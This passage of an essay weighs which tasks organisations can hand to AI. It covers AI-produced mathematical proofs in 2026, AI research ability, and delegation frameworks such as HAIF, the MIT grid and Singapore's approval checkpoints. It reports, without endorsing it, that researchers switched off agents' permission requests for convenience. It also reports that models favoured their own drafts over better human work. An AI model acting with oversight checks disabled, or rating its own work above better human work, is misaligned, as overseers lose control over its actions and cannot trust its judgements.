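Doctors can correct most bad renewals by changing the dose, but they can't undo a haemorrhage, so the state wanted extra checks for blood thinners. If doctors wrongly withhold CPR, the patient dies. If they wrongly attempt it, they can withdraw treatment later, but she may spend her last weeks on a ventilator she never wanted. Canada's immigration department could reduce the risk of automation by letting software approve applications but never refuse them. A similar limit wouldn't work for a medical proxy, because one that could only accept treatment couldn't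 help patients who want to refuse it.

Few people would feel wronged if nobody had thought deeply about their blood pressure tablets, as long as the dose was right. But for end-of-life decisions, some participants wanted a person to decide even when they agreed with the machine, and families may need to take part so that they can accept the death. These interests can conflict with the patient's. A hospital could respect both by having the agent report what the patient said, how recently she said it and which situations she had considered, and letting a relative or doctor decide whether that covers her present condition. For the six participants who had nobody they trusted, a stranger might have to decide, so the agent's account would deserve more weight.

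## Mathematics and research: which creative work AI now does

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that creative tasks have to stay with people, because finding a proof may take creativity and a computer can check the result line by line. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. There is much less evidence that these systems can choose which problems are worth solving, or that they do as well in research whose results are harder to check.

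### What AI systems proved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smoothly moving fluid reaches infinite speed. In September an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

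On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

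*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes two more results from November. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved, with a lot of help from AI, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859 that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. He announced it in a four-page note and published the proof as 17 million lines of computer code.

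djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. Before 2026, the record for a single year was four.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI succeeds in mathematics merely because computers are good at finding counterexamples. A single even number without a certain property refutes the conjecture that every even number has it, and a machine can try a great many numbers. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted a similar share in the October manuscripts, 78 of 372.

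### What was new in one proof

One of the October manuscripts came close to the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before Alpöge's proof. Both concern the zeta function, which gives a value for almost every point on a plane. Its zeros, the points where that value is 0, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at 1/2.

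Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions along the edges of the strip, and these regions narrowed with height. The model proved that there are no zeros to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, there are none to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip's width at every height.

The October result limits the difference between the number of primes below *x* and the standard estimate to about *x* to the power 7/8, ignoring slowly growing factors. For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the result limits the error in the estimate to roughly 10⁷⁰. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would reduce that limit to roughly 10⁴⁰.

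The 199-page manuscript contains a new sieve, a technique for counting primes by eliminating other numbers. Its stated main contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. One commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues described its originality as "nothing much", while the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. These opinions can both be right, because a combination of known methods can be both new and valuable, and people's creative work often consists of such combinations.

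Other proofs in the same wave of results look stranger. Claude solved a problem about the limits of computation that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, and wrote a 70-page article explaining the proof. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua says a human mathematician would never have thought to use the tools Claude chose. Shashua runs a company that sells AI of this kind, so he has an interest in the claim, but there is other evidence that some AI-made ideas are useful. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in May, and that within a week people had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture.

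If creativity means producing something new and valuable, AI systems were clearly creative in mathematics in 2026. A rule that reserved every creative task for people would have prevented their results.

### Why mathematics suits AI so well

A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Nobody has to follow the argument in either version to know that the theorem is true.

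Such checking helps in both training and use. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best where a computer can recognise success automatically, as in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Once the model is in use, checking lets its owner try thousands of problems and keep only the proofs that work.

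Suppose instead that a hospital wants to prevent elderly patients from falling. Testing each idea takes a year and several hundred patients. At OpenAI's October success rate, the hospital would have to run about ten trials for each useful result, and some of the failed ones would hurt patients, whereas OpenAI's failures only used up computing time. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that even physics depends on experiments to settle which of several possible theories is true. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

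Computer checking is incomplete in mathematics too. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody has to check that the statement expresses the original question. Left to Solve, a website where volunteers' AI agents work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Some were valid proofs of questions mistranslated into Lean, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Robodebt's software made the same kind of error when it correctly calculated an average that did not answer the legal question. The risk is small for the October result on the zeta function, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. But only 42% of the October problems came with a complete Lean proof, and the three proofs that OpenAI withdrew had none.

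### Choosing problems and inventing concepts

An AI system can prove a conjecture only after somebody has stated it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who lists them on a website, worked out the most sensible version of each. In October OpenAI also gave its model the 4,000 problems, so the model's record shows how well it solves problems but little about how well it would have chosen them.

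Judging which results matter is another separate task. *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses mathematicians' opinions to sort the open problems in one of its tests by significance. AI systems also make such judgements. The claim that the October manuscripts solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems rests on a ranking that AI produced, and Lean can't check that ranking or Epoch AI's classification.

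David Bessis, a former academic mathematician, puts more weight on inventing concepts than on proving theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he writes that his best theorem came to him just before a conference talk, and that the proof felt obvious. Most of the work had gone into finding the right way to see the subject. His account suggests that counting proved theorems can miss the hardest part of the work.

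Magnetic resonance scans once took half an hour or more, until researchers in the mid-2000s showed that a computer could reconstruct the image from far fewer measurements. The mathematician who describes this in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* believes that current AI models would not have known to ask the question behind this work. This is an informed guess that nobody has tested. One test would be to train a model only on research published before 2000 and ask it which problems in medical imaging deserve attention. thezvi thinks it isn't yet possible to show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, but expects that to change soon.

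Handing proofs over to AI may also make good problems scarcer. Defector argues that mathematicians come up with new conjectures, and learn to tell which are promising, while struggling with old ones. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers have already stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers so that AI companies' bots can't collect them. If an organisation automates only the solving of problems, in ten years its people may therefore be worse at choosing which ones to work on.

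### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a broader version of this argument in a declaration on 11 September. Tao (2026), who also signed it, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

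A proxy is something people measure because it usually goes together with what they really want. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution almost always contained a new idea, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will break this connection between solving problems and developing new ideas. They also complain that companies announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. They still think AI could speed up real mathematical study.

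The Riemann proof, published ten weeks later, fits their description well. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof did not answer "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. James Maynard, who had signed the declaration, told the BBC he thought no person yet fully understood the proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. But the connection has not broken in every case. People found a new use for the May counterexample within a week, and Claude explained its solution to Valiant's problem in an article of ordinary length.

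Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. The comparison is limited, since the people who wrote those pages at least understood the parts they wrote.

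The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was enthusiastic about the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he expects people to do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the manuscripts once they understand them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. If AI could do both, an engineer would lose little by not understanding a theorem. The medallists' case would then depend on whether human understanding is worth having for its own sake, which is a "never" reason that no test result can remove.

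If people keep choosing the problems, there is also the question of which people should choose. OpenAI says it drew on the recommendations of an independent group of mathematicians when it released the October results. According to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, a protest group called the Association for Human Mathematics replied that the mathematicians had begun their advice by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. The people who chose the 4,000 problems worked for the company whose model was being tested.

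### Research that takes longer to check

In November Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Graders marked the work by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

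On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In mathematics that preference would do little harm, because Lean rejects a faulty proof regardless of how the model rates it. Research reports have no equivalent check, so a model choosing among its own drafts may choose badly, and producing more drafts won't necessarily help. This is one organisation's work judged by its own standards, and hand-marked scores are less certain than benchmark results, but these weaknesses are to be expected where no automatic check exists.

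The same month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a related comparison of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

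METR also gave models tasks that are harder to score, such as designing new tests of AI. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so models' weakness on them may not last.

An older pair of experiments shows how long it can take to find out whether a research idea is good. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked specialists in language technology to judge research ideas without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 specialists carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote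 a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared.

These experiments used models from 2024, so they are poor evidence about what current systems would propose. Their findings about the reviewers are more likely to remain true. Experts reading a one-page proposal were impressed by qualities that did not hold up when the idea was carried out, and a committee choosing among AI-written proposals could make the same mistake. An organisation that wants to know whether a newer model has better ideas has to carry some of them out.

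### Who proposes and who selects

The developers of Atria Dawn, a Chinese AI model, recorded who did what while they built it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from 56 participants and, for each decision, distinguishes who proposed an option from who selected it.

| Decision | AI proposed and a person selected | A person made the final choice, whoever proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals or scope | 16.9% | 93.4% |
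| Methods or parameters | 55.4% | 85.5% |

AI proposed 64.6% of the options in decisions about methods but made the final choice in only 9.2% of those decisions. The developers say that most of its proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already set, and that new ways of working still came from researchers.

People also helped to resolve the difficulty in 76% of the 588 tasks where one was recorded, usually by explaining what was missing or diagnosing the problem. They took over the work themselves in only 0.7%. They asked for or made substantial changes to more than half of the main outputs, but the AI carried out the changes in three quarters of those cases.

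The records suggest that a research task often divides better into proposing, selecting and carrying out than into a human part and a machine part. They do not show that people selected better than the AI would have, because nobody ran the rejected options for comparison. The participants were also describing their own work on a project they had a stake in, and many answers relied on memory. To test what human selection added, the developers could have let the AI choose in a random tenth of cases and compared the results.

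It is also unclear how deliberately the team divided the work. Many researchers turned off the permission requests an agent normally makes before acting, so that long jobs would not stall. The developers concede that, in practice, convenience determined how much authority the agents had.

### Creative or checkable?

Tasks can be creative or routine and, independently, easy or hard to check. Some cases from mathematics, research and public offices fit as follows:

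| | Quick and reliable to check | Slow or difficult to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Creative** | Proving a conjecture already stated in Lean | Choosing a research direction, designing a useful test |
| **Routine** | Calculating a fee from a table | Summarising sixty pages for a benefits officer |

AI does very well at proofs, which are among the creative tasks in the top row. In the bottom row, the routine summary of the bus driver's file omitted the letter that mattered most. METR also found models weaker than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though scoring doesn't require anyone to come up with new ones. On this evidence, how well somebody can check the result is a better guide than creativity to what AI can be trusted to do alone.

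Some evidence supports drawing the line at creativity instead. Epoch AI found that models reused old ideas, and Atria Dawn's researchers saw AI propose far fewer goals than methods. But both findings concern work that is also hard to check, so they can't show which of the two properties caused the trouble. Separating them would require a creative task that AI does badly even though a computer can check the result. One place to look is Epoch AI's collection of open problems, described in *FrontierMath*, where each problem comes with a program that can test any proposed solution.

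AI can also fail at work that is possible to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working on their own, succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for users. Programmers can test such code, so the low figure must have other causes, perhaps how much an agent has to know about the company's own systems. But if the code fails a test, the company at least knows not to use it.

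The same product can also be easy to check for one quality and hard to check for another. Lean settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which may be enough for a programmer who wants to rely on it, but 76,000 lines of code are little help to a lecturer who has to explain why it is true. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi likewise complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Before handing over a creative task, an organisation therefore has to know which quality it needs and whether the available check measures it.

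Choosing a research problem partly involves forecasting, and people can eventually check forecasts. A research funder could ask an AI system which of 200 proposed trials will produce a useful treatment, then compare its predictions with a committee's after five years. But if the funder can afford only one more trial, it must still judge whether to prevent falls among elderly patients or treat a rare childhood cancer, even if the forecasts are perfect. Awarding the last grant in the town office requires the same kind of judgement.

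## Methods organisations use to sort tasks

Researchers, companies and governments have published methods for deciding how far to trust AI with a task. Several include how well somebody can check the result as a criterion, usually alongside others such as how serious a mistake would be.

A phone company is considering AI agents for four tasks: reconciling the accounts each month (comparing them with the bank statements and explaining any differences), drafting an advertisement for the marketing team, handling a customer's request to upgrade to a plan with more data, and deciding whether to dismiss a saleswoman who has missed her targets for six months. The methods produce similar results for the upgrade but very different ones for the dismissal.

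### Criteria and how to combine them

Lubars and Tan grouped people's reasons for delegating or keeping a task into four factors. Motivation covers whether someone enjoys the task, wants to learn it or thinks it is valuable. Difficulty includes the effort, expertise, creativity and social skills the task requires. Risk concerns how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and whether somebody has to answer for it. Trust depends on whether the machine seems capable, its actions can be explained and it acts in the person's interests.

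The four factors describe preferences, and no rule combines them into a decision. But they include whether people want to do a task themselves, which most later methods leave out. On a scale from 1 (a person alone) to 4 (AI alone), respondents gave scheduling an important business meeting a 3 and reading their child a bedtime story a 1.8. They thought the story was less risky, but they wanted to read it themselves. These averages are rough because each task received few answers. Still, an employer who considers only cost and accuracy could automate the part of a job that staff most enjoy.

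A research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses just two criteria. In MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing for managers, ambiguity is how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk is how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. Together they give four types of decision:

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: AI acts, and a person watches for patterns | Consequential: AI acts within fixed limits, and people monitor it and handle exceptions |
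| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: AI produces options, and people choose among them | Strategic: people lead, and AI supplies analysis |

A manager can use this grid in a minute, but it doesn't account for the AI's past performance, so it gives the same answer for a new agent as for one that has run for a year without errors.

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, makes past performance one of four inputs. HAIF, the Human–AI Integration Framework, is a method for teams that plan their work in short cycles. The team rates how well defined the task is (structuredness), how easily somebody can verify the result, and how serious an error would be. It also rates the AI's record on this particular type of task as unproven, emerging, established or mature. The ratings lead to one of five arrangements:

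- **Tier 1:** a person does the work with help from AI.
- **Tier 2:** AI produces the work, and a person reviews all of it before it goes out.
- **Tier 3:** AI works alone, and people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20%.
- **Tier 4:** AI works alone within set limits, and people deal with exceptions and carry out occasional audits.
- **AI-restricted:** the team does not use AI for the task.

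| Structuredness | Verifiability | AI's record | Low cost of error | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
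| Low in either one | Low in either one | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

Canada's questionnaire adds up points, so a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. Under HAIF, by contrast, a task never rises above Tier 2 if an error would have very serious consequences, however good the AI's record is.

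A new type of task starts as unproven, whatever the model can do elsewhere. A model that has proved famous theorems, for example, still has no record of reconciling this company's accounts. Moving a type of task up from Tier 1 takes at least three work cycles without a critical error, and the later steps take at least five and eight. Any team member can require an immediate move down.

The table bars AI from unproven tasks where errors have very serious consequences, and under HAIF only evidence gathered at lower tiers counts, so the AI can never build the record it needs to be allowed to do those tasks. A team could test the AI on last year's cases, where its mistakes would hurt nobody, but that would not strictly follow the rule. The table also leaves out 7 of the 36 possible combinations of the first three ratings. One of these, which must be common in practice, is a well-structured, easily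 checked task on which the AI's record is still emerging.

### Dividing a task before sorting it

The MIT grid and HAIF give one answer for each decision or item of work. Other methods first divide the task into parts, because each part may need different treatment.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, lists eleven properties of a task, including verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). The paper doesn't combine these properties into a score. The delegator, which may itself be an AI system, has to balance quality against cost, speed and privacy. The paper's one firm condition is that somebody must be able to verify the outcome precisely. If nobody can, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until each one can be checked.

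Splitting the task into checkable pieces works up to a point for the dismissal. An agent can list the targets the saleswoman missed, and a colleague can compare the list with the sales records. The agent can also check whether she received the written warnings that company policy requires. Somebody still has to decide whether she should lose her job, and no further splitting will make that decision checkable. Tomašev and colleagues let the delegator assign such pieces to people.

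Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, call their method "judgment-first" because it starts with what the accountant should keep doing rather than what the model does well. They sort each piece of work by its stage (collecting evidence, analysing it, reaching a conclusion or communicating it) and by whether it is information-intensive or evaluative. Work is information-intensive if the criteria are fixed and somebody can check the result by tracing or recalculating it. It is evaluative if accepting the result means choosing between defensible assumptions or deciding whom to believe.

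In one example, a lender has 1,000,000 in outstanding loans, assumes that 3% of that amount will default and expects to lose 40% of whatever does. Calculating the expected loss of 12,000 is information-intensive work, while deciding whether 3% is still realistic as the economy worsens is evaluative. Both kinds of work can occur at any stage. Applying an approved threshold in the concluding stage takes no judgement, but deciding at the start whether an email is credible evidence does.

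The phone company's reconciliation divides the same way. Matching 3,000 payments to their invoices is information-intensive. A €4,000 payment with no invoice could be a mistake, a delay or a fraud, and somebody has to judge whether the explanation is believable.

Huang and colleagues set five conditions that a company should meet before it even tests letting a model lead on a piece of work:

- The criteria and main assumptions are fixed.
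- The model has authorised access to the evidence.
- This version of the model has passed local tests.
- Somebody can check the sources and calculations independently.
- An accountable reviewer can deal with exceptions.

If the company doesn't know whether it meets a condition, it has to assume that it doesn't. Canada's rule, by contrast, gives unknown answers the fewest risk points.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance that applies to single actions. It acknowledges that people cannot continuously watch everything agents do at scale, so it recommends that organisations choose checkpoints where a person must approve, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. In one of its examples, an agent needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or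 making a payment above a set amount.

This works well for the advertisement, since an agent can write fifty drafts that the company can delete, and a person approves the one it will publish. The dismissal is harder. A checkpoint before the letter goes out would catch the irreversible step, but by then the agent may already have chosen which of the saleswoman's results to put in her file. The summary of the bus driver's pension claim also did its damage at a step that looked harmless and reversible.

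### Four tasks, two sets of answers

The table below compares the MIT grid with HAIF. MIT CISR classifies a financial reconciliation agent and plan upgrades as consequential, and marketing content as exploratory. It does not discuss dismissals, but they fit its definition of a strategic decision. The HAIF ratings assume that agents have already reconciled accounts and upgraded plans long enough to have a mature record.

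| Task | MIT grid | HAIF ratings | HAIF result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts | AI acts within limits, people handle exceptions | Structured, verifiable, high cost of error | Tier 2: a person reviews everything |
| Drafting an advertisement | AI produces drafts, people choose | Hard to verify, low cost | Tier 1: a person writes with AI help |
| Upgrading a plan | AI acts within limits, people handle exceptions | Structured, verifiable, medium cost | Tier 3: AI acts, people check a sample |
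| Dismissing an employee | People lead, AI supplies analysis | Unstructured, high cost | AI-restricted |

Reconciliation and upgrades fall in the same box of the MIT grid, but HAIF separates them because a mistake in the accounts could end up in the annual report, while the company can refund a customer it has overcharged. The lower rating for upgrades is debatable, though. One New Zealand, the phone company that MIT CISR uses as its main example, decided that it must never get a price wrong. A company with the same view would rate a wrong upgrade as serious, and HAIF would then require a person to review every upgrade.

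MIT CISR argues against reviewing each case in this way. At One New Zealand, AI agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in its app, and the company concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. For high-stakes tasks with a clear right answer, HAIF requires a person to review each result, whereas MIT CISR requires only strict limits and someone to handle exceptions.

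HAIF and the MIT grid also differ on the advertisement. Under HAIF, it stays at Tier 1 however many drafts succeed, because nobody can verify objectively that an advertisement is good. In the MIT grid, the low risk is a reason to experiment. The company could move the task to a higher tier by judging advertisements on clicks, which are easy to check. But the AI would then be producing advertisements that people click on, which may not be the ones that serve the brand.

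The methods differ most on the dismissal. HAIF excludes AI from it, while MIT CISR would let AI gather and analyse information. For tasks that are both risky and complex, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose using AI as an adversary that looks for flaws in a person's decision. Huang and colleagues assign it the same role in evaluative accounting work. An agent told to argue against the dismissal might discover that two colleagues with worse sales figures had kept their jobs. HAIF's ban would prevent this check unless the team listed the comparison of sales figures as a separate task.

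Afroogh and colleagues say that nothing justifies leaving AI out completely, but a study they cite doesn't quite support this. It found that in medical screening, doctors did better without AI for some patients at intermediate risk.

HAIF requires a named human owner for every AI output at every tier, and One New Zealand deploys no agent without a named business owner. Both treat accountability as a condition of delegating any task, and neither HAIF nor the MIT briefing uses it to sort tasks. If this is right, accountability cannot separate the tasks AI may do from those it may not, because someone must answer for every task.

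### A rule for comparing costs

HAIF and the MIT grid disagree about reconciliation because they use broad ratings where the answer depends on amounts. A simple rule makes the amounts explicit:

**Expected cost = chance of an undetected error × cost of that error + cost of doing and checking the work**

The company calculates the cost of each arrangement, including having a person do the whole task, and chooses the cheapest. HAIF's record of past performance gives the chance of error, its consequence rating represents the cost of an error, and its verifiability rating represents the cost of checking.

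The next table uses invented figures. A person takes ten hours to reconcile a month's accounts, at €40 an hour. Bara estimates that fully reviewing an AI's work takes 30–60% of the time a person would need to do the task, and the example assumes five hours. Checking a sample takes one hour. The cost of running the AI is small enough to ignore.

| Arrangement | Labour | Chance of undetected error | Total if an error costs €5,000 | Total if an error costs €20,000 |
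|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | €400 | 2% | €500 | €800 |
| AI, sample checked | €40 | 4% | €240 | €840 |
| AI, fully reviewed | €200 | 1% | €250 | €400 |

If an error costs €5,000, checking a sample of the AI's work is slightly cheaper than reviewing all of it, and either is much cheaper than having a person do the work. If an error costs €20,000, full review is by far the cheapest option, and AI with sample checks costs more than a person working alone. The two AI arrangements cost the same when an error costs about €5,300, so this company does better with the MIT grid's lighter supervision below that figure and with HAIF's full review above it.

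The rule also explains why some small tasks are not worth delegating. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which specifying, negotiating and checking the work would take more effort than the task is worth.

The rule has two serious weaknesses. First, it treats errors as separate accidents, but software that misreads one kind of invoice will misread it every month. Robodebt repeated a single mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Second, the cost of an error depends on whose losses the company counts. If it wrongly dismisses the saleswoman, its accounts will show legal fees and the cost of hiring a replacement, but not her lost income.

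### Judgement as working out the payoffs

The rule assumes that somebody already knows how bad each mistake would be. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call finding this out judgement. They separate it from prediction, which machines increasingly supply, and define it as working out the payoffs, meaning how good or bad the result of each action would be in a particular situation.

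An AI system might predict that the saleswoman has a 30% chance of meeting her targets within six months. The finance director and the staff representative both accept this figure and agree that keeping her would cost €20,000 if she missed her targets. The expected cost of keeping her is therefore 70% of €20,000, or €14,000.

The director thinks dismissing someone who would have recovered is an equally bad mistake. Dismissal then has an expected cost of 30% of €20,000, or €6,000, so he would dismiss the saleswoman. The representative puts the cost of that mistake at €100,000, because the saleswoman is 58 and may not find another job. This raises the expected cost of dismissal to €30,000, so the representative would keep her.

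Better prediction can settle a disagreement of this kind, which exists only while the forecast is uncertain. Both would keep the saleswoman if the system could predict with certainty that she would recover, and both would dismiss her if it were certain that she would not.

But suppose her sales fell because she was nursing her dying husband. The representative thinks it would be wrong to dismiss her for that, whether or not her sales recover. The director thinks it would be a mistake to keep anyone who stays below target. They now disagree about what counts as an error, and a sales forecast can't settle that. If the company tested the system on a hundred old cases, the director might count six errors and the representative thirty. The company would have to decide whose view of dismissals is right before it could calculate the single error rate the rule needs.

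All this would count as high ambiguity on the MIT grid and low structuredness in HAIF. But a task whose correct answer is merely hard to find, such as locating an old accounting error among thousands of entries, could get the same ratings. A more capable system could find the error, but it could not settle the argument between the director and the representative.

Someone with the power to decide can make the judgement in advance. One New Zealand did this when its leaders decided that no pricing mistake was acceptable. The phone company's board could likewise decide that nobody may lose their job over poor results during a family illness. Software could then apply the policy to cases it clearly covers, much as an authority can settle how it will use its discretion before automating a decision.

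### What people say they want to delegate

An organisation that doesn't know which payoffs to use might ask people what they want AI to do. Two large surveys since Lubars and Tan's have covered this question, one about work and one mainly about everyday life.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. They asked how much the workers would want AI to do 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs if it could do them completely. For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above "moderately". Only about 7% of tasks averaged "a lot" or more, and only about 6% averaged "slightly" or less. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favourable answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. In 45.2% of occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership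 with AI.

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate whether current systems could do each task, and combined these ratings with the workers'. Tasks that workers want automated and AI can do are in the "green light" zone. Tasks that AI can do but workers object to automating are in the "red light" zone. Tasks that workers want automated but AI cannot yet do are opportunities for research. The experts gave their ratings in early 2025, so AI can probably now do many of the tasks in that last group.

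In recorded interviews, 28% of the workers voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted that it was accurate or reliable, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16% objected that it lacked human qualities. The most common objection was therefore one that could fade as AI improves.

The newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), used 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. From April to July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each judged one scenario from each area, giving 2,601 answers. Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

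| Area | Average (0 = none, 4 = entire task) | Wanted AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% |

As in 2019, trust in the AI was closely tied to willingness to delegate. People who rated their trust one point higher on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation, after the researchers allowed for other differences. People who had used AI for the task before also tended to want more automation, as did those who expected to save money. People who feared that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted less. This fear is close to the motivation factor that most organisations' methods leave out.

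Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. Their evidence is stronger for involvement than for the final say. In 66% of the usable written answers, people asked for AI to help or work alongside them. In 48%, they asked for it to do the task itself, and some asked for both. People explicitly asked to review, approve or control its work in only 9% of answers. Some may have taken that control for granted, but it is impossible to tell how many from the answers.

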